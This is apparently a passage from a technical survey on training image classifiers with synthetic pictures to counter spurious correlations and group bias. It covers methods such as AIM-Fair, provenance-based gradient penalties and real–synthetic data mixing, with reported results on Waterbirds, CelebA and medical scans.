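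They report better results than *From Fake to Real*, although they also used an extra training objective that groups pictures with the same label. Their best versions did about as well as Group DRO on the original datasets and much better at a bias ratio of 99.9%. There were too few rare examples for adapting the generator, so to produce images of blond men, for instance, they adapted it to photographs of blond women and changed the prompt.

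*AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. It starts with a network trained on biased photographs and continues training it on balanced synthetic pictures, but updates only some of its weights. It chooses those weights by comparing gradients, which are the direction and strength with which a dataset would change each weight in training. The gradients come from the real photographs, a synthetic set with the same bias, and the balanced synthetic set. The first two datasets differ mainly in their source, and the last two mainly in their bias.

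Here are two parts of a network, with made-up gradients reduced to single numbers:

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Real, biased | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic, biased | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Synthetic, balanced | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Difference due to source | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Difference due to bias | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Update it? | Yes | No |

The method updates only the parts of the network that are highly sensitive to bias but not very sensitive to whether an image is real or synthetic. On CelebA and UTKFace, this preserved accuracy and gave fairer results than updating the whole network. The real photographs don't need group labels, but the designer has to know the nuisance factor to build the biased synthetic set.

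Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, use synthetic pictures to label the backgrounds of photographs, but leave the synthetic pictures out of the final training set. They generate 50 pictures of forests and 50 of oceans and lakes, all without birds, and find the direction in a trained network's activations that separates the two sets. They use this direction to give every photograph a background label, and train on the photographs with Group DRO, which uses those labels. Because both sets of generated pictures are synthetic, signs that a picture is synthetic can't help separate them.

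On Waterbirds and CelebA, this approach performed nearly as well as Group DRO with human labels. Compared with other methods that don't use such labels, it improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12.6% on Waterbirds and 33.1% on CelebA. But it adds no new birds to the data, so it can't help a group that has no photographs.

### Using the origin of each pixel

When an image model edits a photograph, some of the pixels still come from the original. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* uses this to discourage a network from relying on the others:

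1. An image model changes the surroundings of a bird and leaves the bird alone.
2. A program compares the two versions and marks each pixel as changed or unchanged.
3. During training, the program computes the *input gradient*, which measures how much the score for the correct label would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. Training penalises large gradients on the changed pixels.

In symbols,

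total loss = classification loss + α × Σ (gradient at each changed pixel)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the waterbird score is 0.8 × bird pixel + 0.5 × background pixel. The gradients are 0.8 and 0.5, and only the second counts, so the penalty is 0.25α. Reducing the background's weight to 0.1 lowers it to 0.01α. The network can rely on the bird as much as before.

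The table shows average accuracy when the edited pictures come from ALIA, which edits pictures to match varied scene descriptions. CUB covers 200 bird species, and iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals from around the world.

| Training | Waterbirds | CUB | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 62.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| With ALIA pictures | 71.4% | 71.7% | 83.5% |
| With ALIA pictures and the penalty | 80.7% | 72.0% | 84.4% |

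The penalty helped most on Waterbirds, where the main spurious correlation is between the background and the label. It can only be applied to edited pictures, so the network could in principle still use the background in unedited photographs. The gain on Waterbirds suggests that the effect largely carries over to these photographs, though worst-group results would be a better test.

Comparing two pictures is a crude way to find the bird, and many of the resulting outlines included bits of background. Even so, enlarging or shrinking the outlined area by 30% lowered the score on Waterbirds by less than one point. But a completely wrong outline does harm. In a related test on locating birds, a program had pasted the pictures together, so it had an exact record of where each pixel came from. Accuracy was 62.3% without the penalty, 65.1% with the correct record and 60.5% with a random one. The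 penalty also increased memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes in that test.

### What purely synthetic training loses

Training only on synthetic pictures would avoid the source marker, but the network would then have to recognise real birds without having trained on any. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers on generated pictures of 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on photographs. They generated the pictures with thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With prompts that gave only the category's name, newer models generally produced worse training data, although they followed prompts better.

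The same thing happened when networks had to find objects and draw boxes around them. The score is average precision, out of 100.

| Source of the training pictures | Released | Score on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 3.1 |

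Adamkiewicz and colleagues found two main causes. The newer models tended to produce similar, polished pictures with little of the variety in real photographs. The pictures' fine textures were also less realistic than their overall shapes. Prompting the models with detailed captions of real photographs restored some of the variety but did little for the textures. This method is also limited for rare groups, which have few photographs to caption.

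Part of the loss comes from the step in which these image models convert a compressed representation into pixels. Compressing and restoring real photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to 70.6% with Flux. These drops are nearly equal, so the step doesn't explain why Flux did worse.

A generator designed to produce training data can do much better than an ordinary one. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) guides generation with image features from a separate vision network. Classifiers trained only on the generated images outperformed one trained on real data when the synthetic set was three times as large. Classifiers trained on images from an ordinary generator guided by category names scored at most 68.5%, while with one version of the feature-guided generator they scored 78.8%. However,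 if the features come from collected photographs, the generator may reproduce the correlations in those photographs.

The gap has also narrowed in face recognition. Training on a synthetic dataset from 2021 gave an average accuracy of 74.75%, against 94.78% for training on CASIA, a set of real faces. *SteerFace* (2026) reports a gap of 1.06%. But CASIA is an easy standard. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that the best synthetic dataset it examined beat CASIA but fell short of several newer real ones.

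Odunlami and colleagues prove that good results on synthetic data guarantee little about real pictures if the generator does not cover their full variety. In practice, however, among 90 network designs trained on synthetic pictures, those with fewer errors on synthetic tests also tended to have fewer on photographs. For the best of the four image models, errors on one test explained 92% of the variation in errors on the other. A synthetic test can therefore help rank models, but a designer needs photographs to measure their accuracy.

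### How much real data to add

Adding a moderate number of real images can make a synthetic set useful, but a very small number may not be enough. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 synthetic scan images, balanced by sex and age, to different amounts of real data.

| Real images | Synthetic images | Score in the worst of ten groups |
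|---|---|---|
| 58,499 | None | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset | None | 0.204 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.309 |

The average score didn't fall. With only 500 real images, though, adding the same synthetic set made the results worse, because the classifier learned mostly from images unlike those in the test set. The study mixed the two sources in one training set, so mixing can help even when images carry signs of which source they came from. The study doesn't show whether training in two stages would have helped more.

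Synthetic images can also replace some real ones. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), networks trained on both matched the best accuracy from real images alone with 13% to 40% fewer real images. But adding more synthetic images to a fixed number of real ones didn't consistently improve accuracy.

*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) describes the trade-off with a bound on a classifier's error, which falls as the training set grows and rises with the distance between the real and generated distributions. This distance can differ between groups. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found that a generator reproduced some categories of CIFAR-10 more faithfully than others, which affected accuracy on each. A designer should therefore judge the generator on the rare groups, where it is likely to be weakest.

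### Choosing a scheme

No study has compared all these schemes on the same data, so the following choices are partly a matter of judgement.

| What the designer has | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Dozens of real examples in every group, with group labels | Group DRO or last-layer retraining on the real data |
| The same, but without group labels | Synthetic backgrounds to label the photographs, then Group DRO |
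| Many photographs, almost none from the rare groups, and a generator that can produce those groups | Balanced synthetic pictures first, then real ones |
| A generator that can change backgrounds but draws the birds badly | Edited photographs, with a penalty on the changed pixels |
| A few hundred photographs and a weak generator | More photographs |

The bias ratio matters mainly because it determines how many rare examples a dataset contains. At 95%, a set of 100,000 photographs contains 5,000 rare examples, and synthetic pictures may add little. At 99.9%, the same set contains 100, and a set of 2,000 contains two. In the third row, the designer can use Group DRO in the second stage if there are enough rare examples to learn from, and should otherwise retrain only the last layer.

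The simplest scheme is to fill the rare groups with synthetic data and train on everything together, and it is worth including as a comparison. It is riskiest when the real data are very biased and the generated pictures are easy to recognise as generated, because a model can then label nearly every training picture correctly from its background and whether it is real or generated.

Whichever scheme the designer chooses, some photographs from each rare group should go into the test set.
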